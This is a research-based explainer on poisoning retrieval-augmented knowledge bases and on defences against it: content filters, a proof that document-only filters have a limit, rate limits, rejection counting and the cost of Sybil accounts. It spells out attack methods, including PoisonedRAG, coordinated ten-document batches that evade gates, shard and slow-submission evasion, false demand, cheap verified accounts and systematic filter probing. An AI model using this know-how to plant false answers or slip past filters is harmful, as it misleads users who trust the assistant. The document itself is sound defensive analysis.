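# Access control, rate limits and probing detection as complements to content filters against knowledge-base poisoning

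## How documents enter a knowledge base and where each defence acts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents, called the knowledge base, and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020. A language model's training stops at some date and does not include a company's private files. RAG lets the company supply newer and private material without retraining the model.

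Anyone who can add documents to the knowledge base can try to steer the answers, and a document inserted or altered for this purpose is a poisoned document. A content filter accepts or rejects each document based on its text, or a numerical representation of its text, regardless of who sent it. Because content filters miss some poisoned documents, defenders also restrict who may add documents and how fast, and they watch for people who test the filter to find its gaps. These controls act at different points between the submission of a document and the answer that a user reads, and they use different information.

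### From submission to answer

A company help desk might have an assistant that draws on a staff-written wiki, customer tickets, and web pages that a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) collects from suppliers' sites and user forums. When an employee saves a new wiki page about resetting a customer's password, the page must go through ingestion before the assistant can use it. Ingestion splits a document and indexes it so that it can be retrieved.

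Software first splits the page into chunks of perhaps a paragraph each. Chunk size is a compromise, because large chunks blur the central point of a passage and small ones break up its meaning, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A second program then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An index stores the embeddings with pointers to the original passages.

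When a customer asks how to get back into a locked account, the system also embeds the question, scores the stored chunks by their closeness to it (often by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers), and keeps the *k* best. Experiments commonly set *k* at five or ten. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that rescores these chunks against the question and reorders them. The system then puts the question and the selected chunks into a single prompt, and the language model writes its reply.

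*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two expressions. For a question *q* and a knowledge base *D*, the retriever *R* returns a small set of documents, *D_q = R(q, D)*, and the generator *G* produces the answer, *y = G(q, D_q)*. Neither expression has a term for a document's author, age or truth. Once the wiki page and a customer's ticket are both in the index, the retriever ranks their chunks only by similarity to the question. If the company wants authorship to affect the answer, it has to build that in itself.

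### Who can write to each source

Write access is permission to add, change or delete documents in the knowledge base or in a source that it ingests. On the help desk's wiki, the people with direct write access are employees, perhaps some contractors, and the administrators who run the ingestion software and can put text straight into the index. Other people can have indirect access. If an employee pastes a supplier's instructions into a page, for example, the supplier has in effect written part of it.

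Any customer can write a ticket, which usually means anyone with an email address. Support agents also add text to tickets when they reply or write a closing summary. Site owners and forum members write the crawled pages, and none of them has an account with the company. The company controls only which sites the crawler visits.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, list wikis, forums, crawled pages, user uploads and support tickets as the partly open channels that working systems continuously ingest from. They point out that an attacker who can post to any one of these does not need to break into the store.

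### Corpus poisoning

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) defines corpus poisoning as the insertion of adversarial material into retrievable sources. It notes that a document resembling the user's question can push legitimate evidence out of the top *k* results before any malicious instruction takes effect. A poisoned document therefore does not need to contain a command or odd-looking code. At the help desk, it could be a polite paragraph with the wrong telephone number for account recovery.

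Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with their experiment in *PoisonedRAG*. They reasoned that a poisoned text must meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the text is in its context. In their simplest version, the text opens with the question itself, so that it is similar enough to the question to be retrieved. A short false passage, written by another language model, then leads the model to the attacker's answer. In their running example, the question is who heads OpenAI, and the passage says that Tim Cook has taken the job.

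They inserted five such texts for each target question and measured the attack success rate, defined as the share of target questions for which the system's answer contained the attacker's chosen answer. With 100 questions per dataset and Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the rate was 97% on Natural Questions (a store of about 2.7 million texts), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8.8 million). The paper's headline figure is 90%. The attack needed both parts of the text to reach these rates. When Zou and colleagues inserted only the question, the retriever fetched the text every time on Natural Questions, but the answer changed in 3% of cases. With the false passage alone, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases.

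That comparison also shows why definitions of success need checking. Arzanipour and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful if the retriever returns a poisoned document. By that definition, the bare question almost always succeeds, although it does almost no harm.

The number of poisoned documents matters most for the design of defences, much more than their share of the store, because a document competes for retrieval only with those close to the same question. Five texts in 2.7 million is about two in a million. When Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on a Wikipedia store of 21 million texts, five texts were roughly one in four million, and the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. The success rate rose with the number of poisoned texts up to five, the number of texts retrieved, and then levelled off. Pathak and Sharma, whose different attack filled all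 of the top ten results with ten documents, argue that the same ten suffice as the store grows. An alarm set to go off when suspicious material exceeds 0.1% of a knowledge base would therefore miss these attacks, and a daily quota of fifty pages per wiki account would leave room for several complete attacks a day.

However, the 90% figure comes from an early test of a simple system with short texts, one retrieval step and no reranker. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen attacks under common conditions and measured a 62% success rate for the simple version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 11% when they added more texts containing the correct answers, which competed with the poisoned texts for retrieval. For the help desk, this suggests that a topic with twenty good wiki pages is harder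 to poison than a discontinued product with one.

Splitting and reranking can also weaken the attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that adding both steps cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o from 88% to 13%. Some of the drop may reflect the test settings, since the smallest chunks tested had 128 characters, fewer than a typical PoisonedRAG text. However, an attack adapted to the system with both steps reached 92%. Attackers also do not always need five documents. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports successful attacks with a single poisoned document, even on questions whose answers combine several facts.

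So a success rate of nine attacks in ten can't be assumed for a given help desk. The finding that attacks need only a few documents is more reliable, and that small number makes it difficult to set limits on accounts and submissions.

### The defences in order

Write permissions act before a document enters the knowledge base, and they rely on identity, meaning the account or source the document comes from. At the help desk, they include wiki logins and the crawler's list of sites. They work poorly for tickets because a help desk needs to accept requests from unknown customers, though the company could ingest only the summaries that its own agents write. Identity is more useful when combined with provenance, which is verifiable information on where a document came from and who changed it. Pathak and Sharma observe that open channels typically lack mechanisms for this.

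A rate limit caps how many documents one account or source may submit in a given time. To enforce it, the system has to know which account or source submitted each document.

The content filter judges documents by their content, and two error rates describe its performance. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate, so neither rate is informative without the other. If the help desk ingests 2,000 legitimate documents a day, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% rejects twenty of them daily, and these are lost unless someone reviews them. Against a coordinated attack designed to look like an ordinary upload on a specialist topic, the best classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained had a miss rate of 95.8% at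 a false-positive rate of 1%. They also offer a proof that filters working from documents alone face a general limit here.

A delay before visibility keeps an accepted document out of the search results for a while. The delay itself checks nothing, so its value depends on what reviewers or slower tests discover in the meantime. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) studies a looser arrangement, in which new documents become searchable at once but are removed from search at a deadline unless they pass a check. According to the paper, this limits how long users are exposed but does not solve detection. A customer could still call a wrong number from a poisoned document before the deadline. Holding documents back until the check is complete prevents exposure before the check but makes answers less current.

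Submission monitoring compares each new document with earlier ones, either from the same account or from all accounts. It can detect patterns that no single document shows, such as thirty near-identical tickets about one product.

Checks at retrieval use the questions that users ask and the documents those questions bring up. This information does not exist when a document arrives, so checks at ingestion cannot use it. But by the time a retrieval check runs, the poisoned document is already in the store, and the user has to wait for the check to finish.

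### Four attackers

The weakest relevant attacker is an outsider who uses an open channel, sending tickets or posting on a crawled forum under one name. Every defence on the path works to some degree against this attacker, including the simplest, which is to stop ingesting the channel.

An outsider may also control many accounts that pose as independent people, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. If ten tickets arrive from ten such accounts over two weeks, each account stays far below any sensible rate limit. Pathak and Sharma argue from the structure of the attack that gradual submission from distinct accounts defeats rate limits and burst detectors, but they did not test this against a working limit. How practical the attack is depends largely on the price of an account, since an email address is almost free and a verified customer contract is more expensive.

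An attacker with a stolen account can edit anything its owner can, so write permissions don't stop them. Unusual behaviour may still give them away. For example, if an accounts clerk who has edited two pages in three years suddenly rewrites the password instructions, the change stands out in the edit history, provided someone keeps and reads that history.

An insider is someone with legitimate write access who misuses it. Zou and colleagues name insiders among the routes into a company's private knowledge base, and case reports show that the threat is real. The insider's identity is genuine, and the pace of edits can be normal. The edit history may also look right, because a support engineer who plants one false paragraph in a password page is supposed to edit password pages. Arzanipour and colleagues use the word differently, sorting attackers by what they can observe and defining an insider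 as someone who can see the model's internal workings. That access is separate from the right to edit the wiki, and most people who edit the wiki don't have it.

### Two ways of probing

Probing means submitting many variants of a document and using the responses to learn what a filter accepts. At the help desk, an attacker might send twenty versions of a ticket, note which ones the system rejects, and keep rewording. The submission records show this pattern, and stateful detection is designed to catch it by comparing each submission with earlier ones.

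An attacker can also probe the assistant by asking it questions, which requires no write access. Each answer gives a hint about which documents the retriever found and whether a planted one has taken effect. The weakest attacker in Arzanipour and colleagues' scheme can only ask questions and read the replies. Probing leaves traces in the chat log, which may belong to a different team from the one that runs ingestion.

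The two activities can support each other. Suppose the company doesn't tell senders whether their tickets entered the knowledge base. An attacker could put an unusual phrase in a ticket and then ask the assistant about it. Arzanipour and colleagues formalise this way of inferring a document's presence from the system's answers as document-level membership inference, and treat it mainly as a privacy threat. Here it could also reveal whether the ticket got past the filter. This would be hard to spot by watching only submissions or only the chat, since each would show just one ticket or one odd question from a customer.

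Some attackers need neither kind of probing. In PoisonedRAG's simpler setting, the attacker composes the texts in advance with a separate model and never queries the retriever or the assistant's language model. Pathak and Sharma assume an attacker who already knows the filter and its threshold. An insider might know both from helping to configure the filter, but an outsider would have to find them out, quite possibly by probing.

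## A proof that document-only filters have a limit, and its measurement

Pathak and Sharma (2026) proposed a content filter that inspects each document as it arrives in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. Two months later, in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, they defeated their own filter with a small group of documents and argued that every filter of the same type must fail too. Their argument combines a short proof with a set of measurements. The proof is sound, but it limits filters in practice only if the measurements hold up.

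### The admission gate

The filter searches for hubs, which are documents whose embeddings lie close to many unrelated questions, so the retriever returns them often. A single poisoned hub could affect a large share of a help desk's answers.

To catch hubs, the operator keeps a fixed set of reference questions, called sentinels, and records how similar a document must be to each one to enter its top ten results. For each new document *d*, the gate computes the hub rate *h(d)*, the fraction of sentinels whose top ten *d* would enter. The gate admits the document if *h(d)* is below a threshold *θ* and holds it for review otherwise.

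Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents with 5,571 sentinels. They set *θ* so that the gate stopped 1% of ordinary documents, which put the limit at about four sentinels. At that setting, it caught every malicious hub in their main test. It also stopped 86% of natural hubs, which are legitimate documents that lie close to many questions. Their scope excluded attacks on a single question and attacks that use several documents.

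### Ten unremarkable documents

The gate checks documents one at a time, and a document about a single question is not a hub. In the coordinated attack, an attacker picks one target question and submits about ten documents, each very close to that question and to little else. Each document passes the gate, and together they fill the top ten results. At the help desk, these might be ten short pages about recovering an account on one old product, all giving the same wrong telephone number.

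Pathak and Sharma filled an average of 9.96 of the ten places over five runs, and 9.9 on a live approximate index, the kind production systems use. The attack was easiest on questions that few sentinels resemble, but small adjustments made it work on common questions too. They assumed that the attacker knows both the sentinels and the threshold.

To see whether this changes answers, the researchers wrote ten fluent documents for each target question and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer from whatever the retriever returned. Each document repeated the question's terms and gave a meaningless code as the correct answer. For 88% of targets, the model's reply contained the code, compared with 0% without the attack. The code makes the result easy to score because it can't appear by accident. However, the poisoned documents filled all ten retrieval places, so the model received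 no competing passage.

Experiments in which only some of the retrieved passages are poisoned give mixed results. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, added six differently worded poisoned passages per question to a store of 21 million. On average, about four of the six reached the top ten, and five language models gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of questions. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, retrieved five passages at a time and varied how many were poisoned. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time with one poisoned passage and 58% with three. Scoring explains some of the gap between the studies, because Lee and Kim required an exact match and showed the models that "Unknown" was an acceptable reply, while Li and colleagues counted any reply that contained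 the attacker's answer. The 88% figure therefore applies when every retrieved passage is poisoned, and a question with a few good pages still in its top ten may be safer.

### Checks on whole batches

An obvious response is to compare documents that arrive together. Pathak and Sharma built two checks that do this. One measures how similar the documents in a batch are to each other, and the other measures how much they would be retrieved for the same sentinels. They calibrated both on bulk uploads of real documents about one topic, the legitimate event most likely to cause a false alarm.

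The similarity check caught every attack in its simplest form, where the ten documents were nearly identical. When the attacker made the documents less alike but kept them all close to the target question, an average of 4.5 reached the top ten undetected by either check. Allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10% did not reduce that number. It fell to zero only at a setting that rejected every legitimate same-topic upload. Reducing the sentinels from 5,570 to 1,114 raised the share of the top ten taken up by undetected attack documents from 44% to 88%.

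Other filters depend on the same signal. *CleanBase* (2026) describes a filter that links each document in the knowledge base to its nearest neighbours, keeps only unusually strong links, and labels the tightly linked groups as malicious. An attacker who makes the malicious documents less similar to one another weakens those links.

A similarity filter can still work well against an attacker who varies only the wording. One that Lee and Kim tested flagged 85.8% of their varied groups at a threshold where it also flagged 1.8% of legitimate same-topic pairs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per group and the second is per pair. A legitimate upload of six documents contains fifteen pairs, so the share of legitimate uploads with at least one flagged pair could be much higher than 1.8%.

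### Proposition 1

The failure of two particular checks would not rule out a cleverer third. Pathak and Sharma therefore state a limit for a whole class of filters, namely those that decide using only the embeddings of the documents submitted together and the sentinels. Let *A* be the probability distribution of attack batches and *B* the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size. Recall is the share of attack batches that a filter flags, or one minus the miss rate. For every filter *D* in the class, Proposition 1 gives

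*recall(D) − FPR(D) ≤ TV(A, B)*

where *FPR* is the false-positive rate and *TV* is the total-variation distance. To find this distance, take any set of possible batches and compare the probability that an attack batch falls in it with the probability that a legitimate batch does. The total-variation distance is the largest gap that any set can produce. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no batch can come from both. For a finite list of possible batches *x*, it equals *½ Σ |A(x) − B(x)|*.

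A made-up case with only three kinds of batch shows the calculation.

| Kind of batch | Share of attacks | Share of legitimate uploads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly grouped | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Moderately grouped | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Loosely grouped | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The differences add up to 10 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.05. Flagging every tightly grouped batch gives a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 45%, which is the same 5-point gap.

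The proof starts from the fact that any deterministic filter, however complicated, divides all possible batches into those it flags and those it passes. Its recall is the probability that an attack batch falls in the flagged set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a legitimate batch does. The difference between these two probabilities can't exceed the largest such difference for any set of batches. If a filter makes some decisions at random, its two rates are averages over deterministic filters, so the same bound applies.

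With a distance of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter can catch at most 6% of attack batches. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89. The best achievable recall can also be lower than the bound. In the three-kind example, the best filter with a 1% false-positive rate flags one in 45 of the tightly grouped batches at random and catches only 1.1% of attacks.

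When attacks are rare, most of the alarms such a filter raises are false. Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 batches, ten of them poisoned. A filter at the 6% ceiling would, on average, catch fewer than one poisoned batch and reject about ten legitimate ones.

This mathematics is not new. Tulsiani (2025) proves the same result in rearranged form in a set of university lecture notes, *Information and Coding Theory*, showing that the false-positive rate plus the miss rate is at least one minus the distance. Schnell (2026) applies it in *Who Wrote This?* to software that tries to tell human writing from machine writing. He describes the overlap between two distributions as a property of what the detector observes, so a better algorithm can approach the ceiling but can't raise it.

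In their proposition, Pathak and Sharma let the attacker choose whatever spacing of the documents brings *A* closest to *B*, but the formula doesn't require the attack to still work at that spacing. A batch that perfectly imitates a legitimate upload is harmless if it no longer fills the top ten. Their experiments account for this by counting only documents that take a place in the results.

The abstract also extends the claim to "every ingestion-time filter", which is broader than the class in the proposition. A filter that reads the text, or compares a new telephone number with the one on an existing page, uses more than embeddings and sentinels. The same inequality would apply to it, but with distributions over full texts, which may be further apart. Pathak and Sharma tested one text filter, based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It flagged none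 of their fluent documents, whose median perplexity was 33, against 41 for ordinary ones. But every document in their end-to-end test contained an odd code, which a search for repeated unusual strings would probably have found, whereas a plausible false telephone number would be harder to spot.

### Measuring the distance

Nobody can calculate the distance directly for batches of 1,024-dimensional embeddings, so Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to tell attack batches from legitimate ones. They gave it thousands of examples and every batch measurement they could devise, including similarities within the batch, its shape in embedding space, hub rates and closeness to sentinels.

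They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate batch. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 1.00 against legitimate documents from the collection, including those on niche topics that the sentinels cover poorly. They then built other legitimate batches by taking the embeddings of real documents on one topic and moving them as a group to the kind of location that the attack uses. Against these location-matched batches, the AUC was 0.46, no better than chance.

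When set to a 1% false-positive rate on a stream of legitimate batches that included matched uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads.

The perfect score and the chance score come from the same classifier, so the choice of comparison determines the conclusion. An analysis of which measurements mattered found that the perfect score came entirely from location relative to the sentinels. The classifier had learned that attacks arrive in regions that few sentinels cover, but legitimate documents can arrive there too. If the help desk's company launches a product that no customer has yet asked about, the first ten pages about it may land far from every sentinel, and a filter that relies on location would reject them along with the attacks. A fair test must measure whether the filter can separate an attack from a legitimate upload in the same place,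 and only the matched comparison does this.

It is less clear that the matched uploads resemble real ones. The authors constructed these batches to match the attack, and no one wrote documents with those embeddings. They were the only legitimate batches that confused the classifier, which perfectly separated the real niche topics in the collection from the attack.

A filter that stopped every upload to thinly covered regions would catch all these attacks, and its false-positive rate would equal the share of legitimate batches that arrive there. If that share were one in 200, the rate would be 0.5%. The share in the test stream seems to have been much larger. The reported false-positive rates were 1% overall and 3.8% among matched uploads, which implies that matched uploads made up about a quarter of the stream if the classifier flagged almost no other legitimate batches. Pathak and Sharma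 do not estimate the share for a working system. A help desk that rarely gets new topics could send all such uploads to a reviewer, but a news archive gets new topics every day and would have too many to review.

Pathak and Sharma treat their classifier's failure as a ceiling on what any filter in the class could do, which follows only if their classifier is close to the best possible. A classifier's recall minus its false-positive rate gives a lower bound on the total-variation distance; *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives an equivalent form of this bound. Here the gap between 4.2% and 3.8% shows only that the distance is at least 0.004. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) reports that a classifier's estimate approaches the true distance as its error approaches the minimum. The long list of measurements makes it plausible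 that Pathak and Sharma's classifier is near-optimal, but doesn't prove it.

Results on real text are less extreme. Li and colleagues used only embeddings to compare the passages retrieved for attacked and unattacked questions. Their score had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74 across seven embedding models. At one setting it flagged 51% of attacked questions and 10% of unattacked ones, so the distance in that setting is at least 0.41. Their detector used the user's question, which is not available to a filter at ingestion, and most of their attacks were not designed to evade it. Even with these advantages, it missed about half the attacks at a false-positive rate that few operators would accept. They recommend adding provenance, content checks or usage statistics.

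Pathak and Sharma repeated part of their work on a second collection of general web documents and with five embedding models. The attack survived every combination they tried, but the number of undetected documents in the top ten varied. It rose from 4.5 to 7.8 on the second collection and ranged from 7.6 to 9.3 across the five models. The embedding model behind the original 4.5 produced 8.8 when they rebuilt the checks for the five-model comparison, so the exact numbers depend heavily on calibration. These repetitions used the two batch checks from earlier, and the AUC of 0.46 comes from the main set-up alone.

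### Using information from outside the documents

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a test that uses who sent a document, where it came from or which questions retrieve it. Adding any of these to the observation can increase the distance between attacks and legitimate uploads. If every attack came from a week-old account and every legitimate upload from a long-standing employee, the distance would be 1 even if the documents were indistinguishable. The sender's name may add very little when the attacker is an insider whose account also sends legitimate pages. Strict source rules also produce many false positives on open channels. Pathak and Sharma calculate that rejecting everything from untrusted sources keeps false positives to 1% only if at least 99% of legitimate sources are already trusted.

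Identity can also help by letting the defender group submissions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that two sources of text that differ only slightly become easy to tell apart given enough independent samples, because the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially with the number of samples. An attacker who poisons fifty questions from one account supplies fifty batches, which the defender can pool only by knowing that they belong together. A campaign against a single question supplies only one batch.

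Pathak and Sharma built a detector that uses demand, meaning the questions users ask. It runs at retrieval and combines two signals. The first is the share of a question's top results that entered the store recently, and the second is how few different questions retrieve the same group of new documents. Pages about a newly launched product and the attack's documents are both recent, but many customers' questions retrieve the product pages, while almost none except the target question retrieve the attack's documents.

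They tested the detector on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads on fresh topics. It caught all the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and raised no alarm on the 714 legitimate questions that had retrieved fresh content. They compare this with 4.2% for the best classifier at ingestion. This comparison somewhat overstates the detector's advantage, since the detector relies on legitimate uploads attracting a variety of questions. A new page about a rare fault that one customer asks about would look much like an attack. The detector also needs retrievals, so a user may receive the poisoned answer before the alarm.

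The authors acknowledge four ways around it but tested none of them. An attacker could target a popular question and settle for some of the top ten places. This may be the most serious weakness for a help desk, because the questions most worth poisoning, such as how to reset a password, are popular. The attacker could also spread the documents over several questions that people do ask, so that no group of documents serves only one. A third option is to add documents slowly enough that the early ones no longer count as recent. Finally, the attacker could create false demand by asking the assistant questions that retrieve the planted documents. This needs no write access, and to counter it the operator would have to limit or identify the people who ask questions as well as those who submit documents.

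### Split batches and slow submissions

Every check on a batch depends on having the batch in one place. Large databases divide their contents among several machines, and each portion is called a shard. If each shard compares only the documents it receives, and an attacker's ten documents land on ten different shards, no shard has two of them to compare. Pathak and Sharma showed that the similarity check fails in this situation and works again when it can compare all submissions together.

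The attacker may not need to control where the documents are placed. If a database assigns documents at random to 100 shards, ten documents all land on different shards about 63% of the time. Assigning documents by topic would tend to keep them together. Otherwise the machines have to share information about new documents, and the operator must either hold those documents back until the comparison is complete or let them into the results before then.

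An attacker can also spread a batch over time. A check that compares documents from the same hour cannot connect ten that arrive over two weeks. A longer window requires more storage and includes more legitimate documents that the check could mistake for part of the attack. In their earlier paper, Pathak and Sharma suggest monitoring for many individually acceptable documents that converge on one region, but they report no test of this against this kind of attack.

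Their claim that attackers can defeat rate limits by submitting slowly from distinct accounts is also untested, because the attacks in their experiments arrive as ready-made batches, with no accounts or rate limits.

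## Calculating what limits on submissions and accounts can achieve

A calculation can show when an attacker should be able to defeat a rate limit by submitting slowly from many accounts, because the limit's effect depends on how many submissions the attacker needs. An attacker who already has ten documents that pass the filter needs only ten submissions, but one who has to find such documents by trial and error needs many more, so a limit can delay the attack considerably.

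### Ready documents and documents found by trial

Suppose, for illustration, that the help desk's filter has a miss rate of 5% and each account may submit five documents a day. The calculation also assumes that every variant has the same 5% chance of passing, that trials are independent (one result doesn't change the odds of the next), that the filter doesn't change, and that nobody reacts to repeated rejections.

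One variant fails with probability 0.95, and *n* independent variants all fail with probability 0.95^n. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

*1 − 0.95^n*

which is 23% after 5 tries, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. Since one variant in twenty passes, ten accepted documents need about 200 submissions on average. An unlucky attacker needs more, and about one in twenty would need over 310.

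| Attacker's task | Submissions | Time from one account | Time from twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find ten documents that pass | about 200 | 40 days | 2 days |
| Insert ten documents that already pass | 10 | 2 days | same day |

If the limit were cut to one document a day, the search would take 200 days from one account, but inserting ready documents would take only ten days. An employee who wrote three pages in an afternoon could not submit the last one until the third day.

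A rate limit also does little to slow an attacker when the filter is weak. If a filter missed 95.8% of poisoned documents, as Pathak and Sharma's best classifier did with coordinated batches, an attacker would need only ten or eleven submissions to get ten documents accepted.

The independence assumption is the weakest. Twenty rewordings of one false telephone number may all fail for the same reason, and some topics may be much harder to poison than others. Suppose variants pass 10% of the time on half the topics and never on the other half. The average is still 5%, but after 60 tries the attacker has succeeded on about 50% of topics, rather than the 95% that a uniform 5% pass rate would give. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that using the average difficulty in repeated security tests overstates what repetition achieves, even when the attempts on each task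 are independent.

A smoother spread of pass rates has a similar effect. If the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which also averages 5%, the chance that all *n* tries fail is 19/(19 + *n*). Reaching a 95% chance of success then takes 361 tries, compared with 59 under the simple formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version for language models making repeated attempts at problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the overall failure rate falls only as a power of that number if enough problems have success rates near zero. This slower decline helps a defender only if the attacker insists on a hard topic.

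### Counting rejections

A company can also count how many of an account's submissions the filter rejects. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest contributor who submits ten documents has three or more rejections with probability

*1 − (0.99^10 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 + 45 × 0.01² × 0.99^8) ≈ 0.000114*

or about once in 8,800 cases. An attacker searching from one account expects 9.5 rejections in ten, and in 86% of cases the first three submissions all fail. Suspending an account after three rejections would therefore stop this attacker almost at once.

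The figure for honest contributors also assumes that rejections are independent. But false positives tend to cluster, because a filter that wrongly rejects one page about an unfamiliar product will probably reject the next. If the filter wrongly rejects 20% of pages in a contributor's specialty, that contributor would reach three rejections in ten submissions about a third of the time.

An attacker who uses each account only once or twice never reaches the count. The rule therefore raises the number of accounts needed for 200 submissions to about 100, and waiting longer does not reduce that number.

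The company can instead count rejections across the whole store. A larger company that receives 10,000 legitimate documents a day would expect 100 false rejections a day, with a standard deviation of about ten if rejections are independent. An attacker who makes all 200 submissions in one day adds about 190 rejections, which would be obvious to an operator who checks the daily total. An attacker who spreads them over 200 days adds about one rejection a day. Over the whole period, those 190 extra rejections would be well within chance variation around the expected 20,000. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1.00% to 1.01% would add about as many.

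Between these extremes, detection depends on the period over which the company adds up rejections. Ten extra rejections a day for nineteen days would look normal on any single day, but the total would be more than four standard deviations above the expected 1,900. Real totals vary more than this model allows, since one awkward bulk upload can add dozens of rejections, so a working alarm would need a wider margin. Comparing the rejected texts could link trials that a count alone can't.

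### The price of an account

If each account can make *r* submissions per day, an attacker who needs *N* submissions within *T* days needs *N/(rT)* accounts. A limit per account therefore slows the attack or makes it more expensive, and the added expense depends on what each account costs.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows why it is hard to limit how many identities one attacker can hold. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, where computers with no prior relationship must decide whether two names belong to two different machines. Without a trusted authority, a computer can test this directly only by setting a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant that the network accepts can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, this limit disappears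 because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the minimum resources can show a different identity to each group of three, which yields 333 identities in a network with 1,000 honest members. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can establish that identities are distinct, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

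The help desk's company has such an authority for its employees, since it hires them and can issue one account to each. It has none for people who send tickets, because a mail provider will give the same person many addresses. Even for employees, certification has limits. It doesn't stop an insider who attacks from a single account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* also notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, and that the authority must also discover and revoke stolen identities.

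Many websites ask for a code sent to a phone number, and the price of bypassing this check is public. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a code for a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. At those prices, 200 single-use accounts would cost $52, $20 and $986. These prices are for large consumer platforms. Failed attempts can also raise the cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%.

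One phone number can also support several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) models a resource that costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, each of which costs the attacker a further *c*. For *g* accounts, the attacker pays *g(K + c)* if each account has its own resource and *K⌈g/m⌉ + gc* if accounts share resources, where the brackets mean rounding up. Using prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014, and five accounts per SIM card, the paper finds that pricing each account separately overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. It tests the method on these old prices because no newer study reports all the necessary prices together.

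They also compared ways to close the gap, using 60 accounts and the most expensive SIM cards. The attacker initially pays $5.38. Capping each number at three accounts raises this to $8.74, the full price without sharing, and leaves the cost for someone with one account at about 15 cents. If a single-account code goes up by a cent, only honest users pay more, because the attacker buys SIM cards instead. The model leaves out the cap's effect on people with a legitimate reason to keep more than three accounts on one number. All these sums are small, so a phone check may deter someone posting thousands of fake reviews but not someone who wants to poison one valuable answer.

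### How many trials a methodical search takes

Attackers can search more systematically than by blind trial. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who sends messages to a test account and sees only whether the spam filter blocks them. The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted message and looks for the accepted message closest to the ideal sales pitch.

Lowd and Meek concentrated on linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any value, the attacker changes a blocked message towards an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips, which shows that the last feature changed has some weight. The attacker then moves each other feature up or down until the verdict flips again, which gives that feature's relative weight. They proved that the number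 of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Features that record whether a word is present are harder to analyse. Even deciding whether one word matters is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But if every changed word counts equally, the attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, in a polynomial number of trials.

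Lowd and Meek tested the second method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of trials per search ranged from 9,000 with a list of 1,000 words to 261,000 with a list of 23,000. At five submissions a day, 9,000 trials would take one account almost five years and twenty accounts 90 days. At the same rate, 261,000 trials would take twenty accounts about seven years.

Those medians reflect a demanding goal, since more than half the searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. An attacker who will accept any effective message can stop much earlier, and Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of the subject greatly reduces the number of trials. Suppose an accepted and a rejected document differ in 1,000 words. An attacker who halves the difference with each trial needs only ten trials to find a point where changing one more word flips the verdict, and one account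 can make them in two days. The accepted text at that point may no longer carry the attack.

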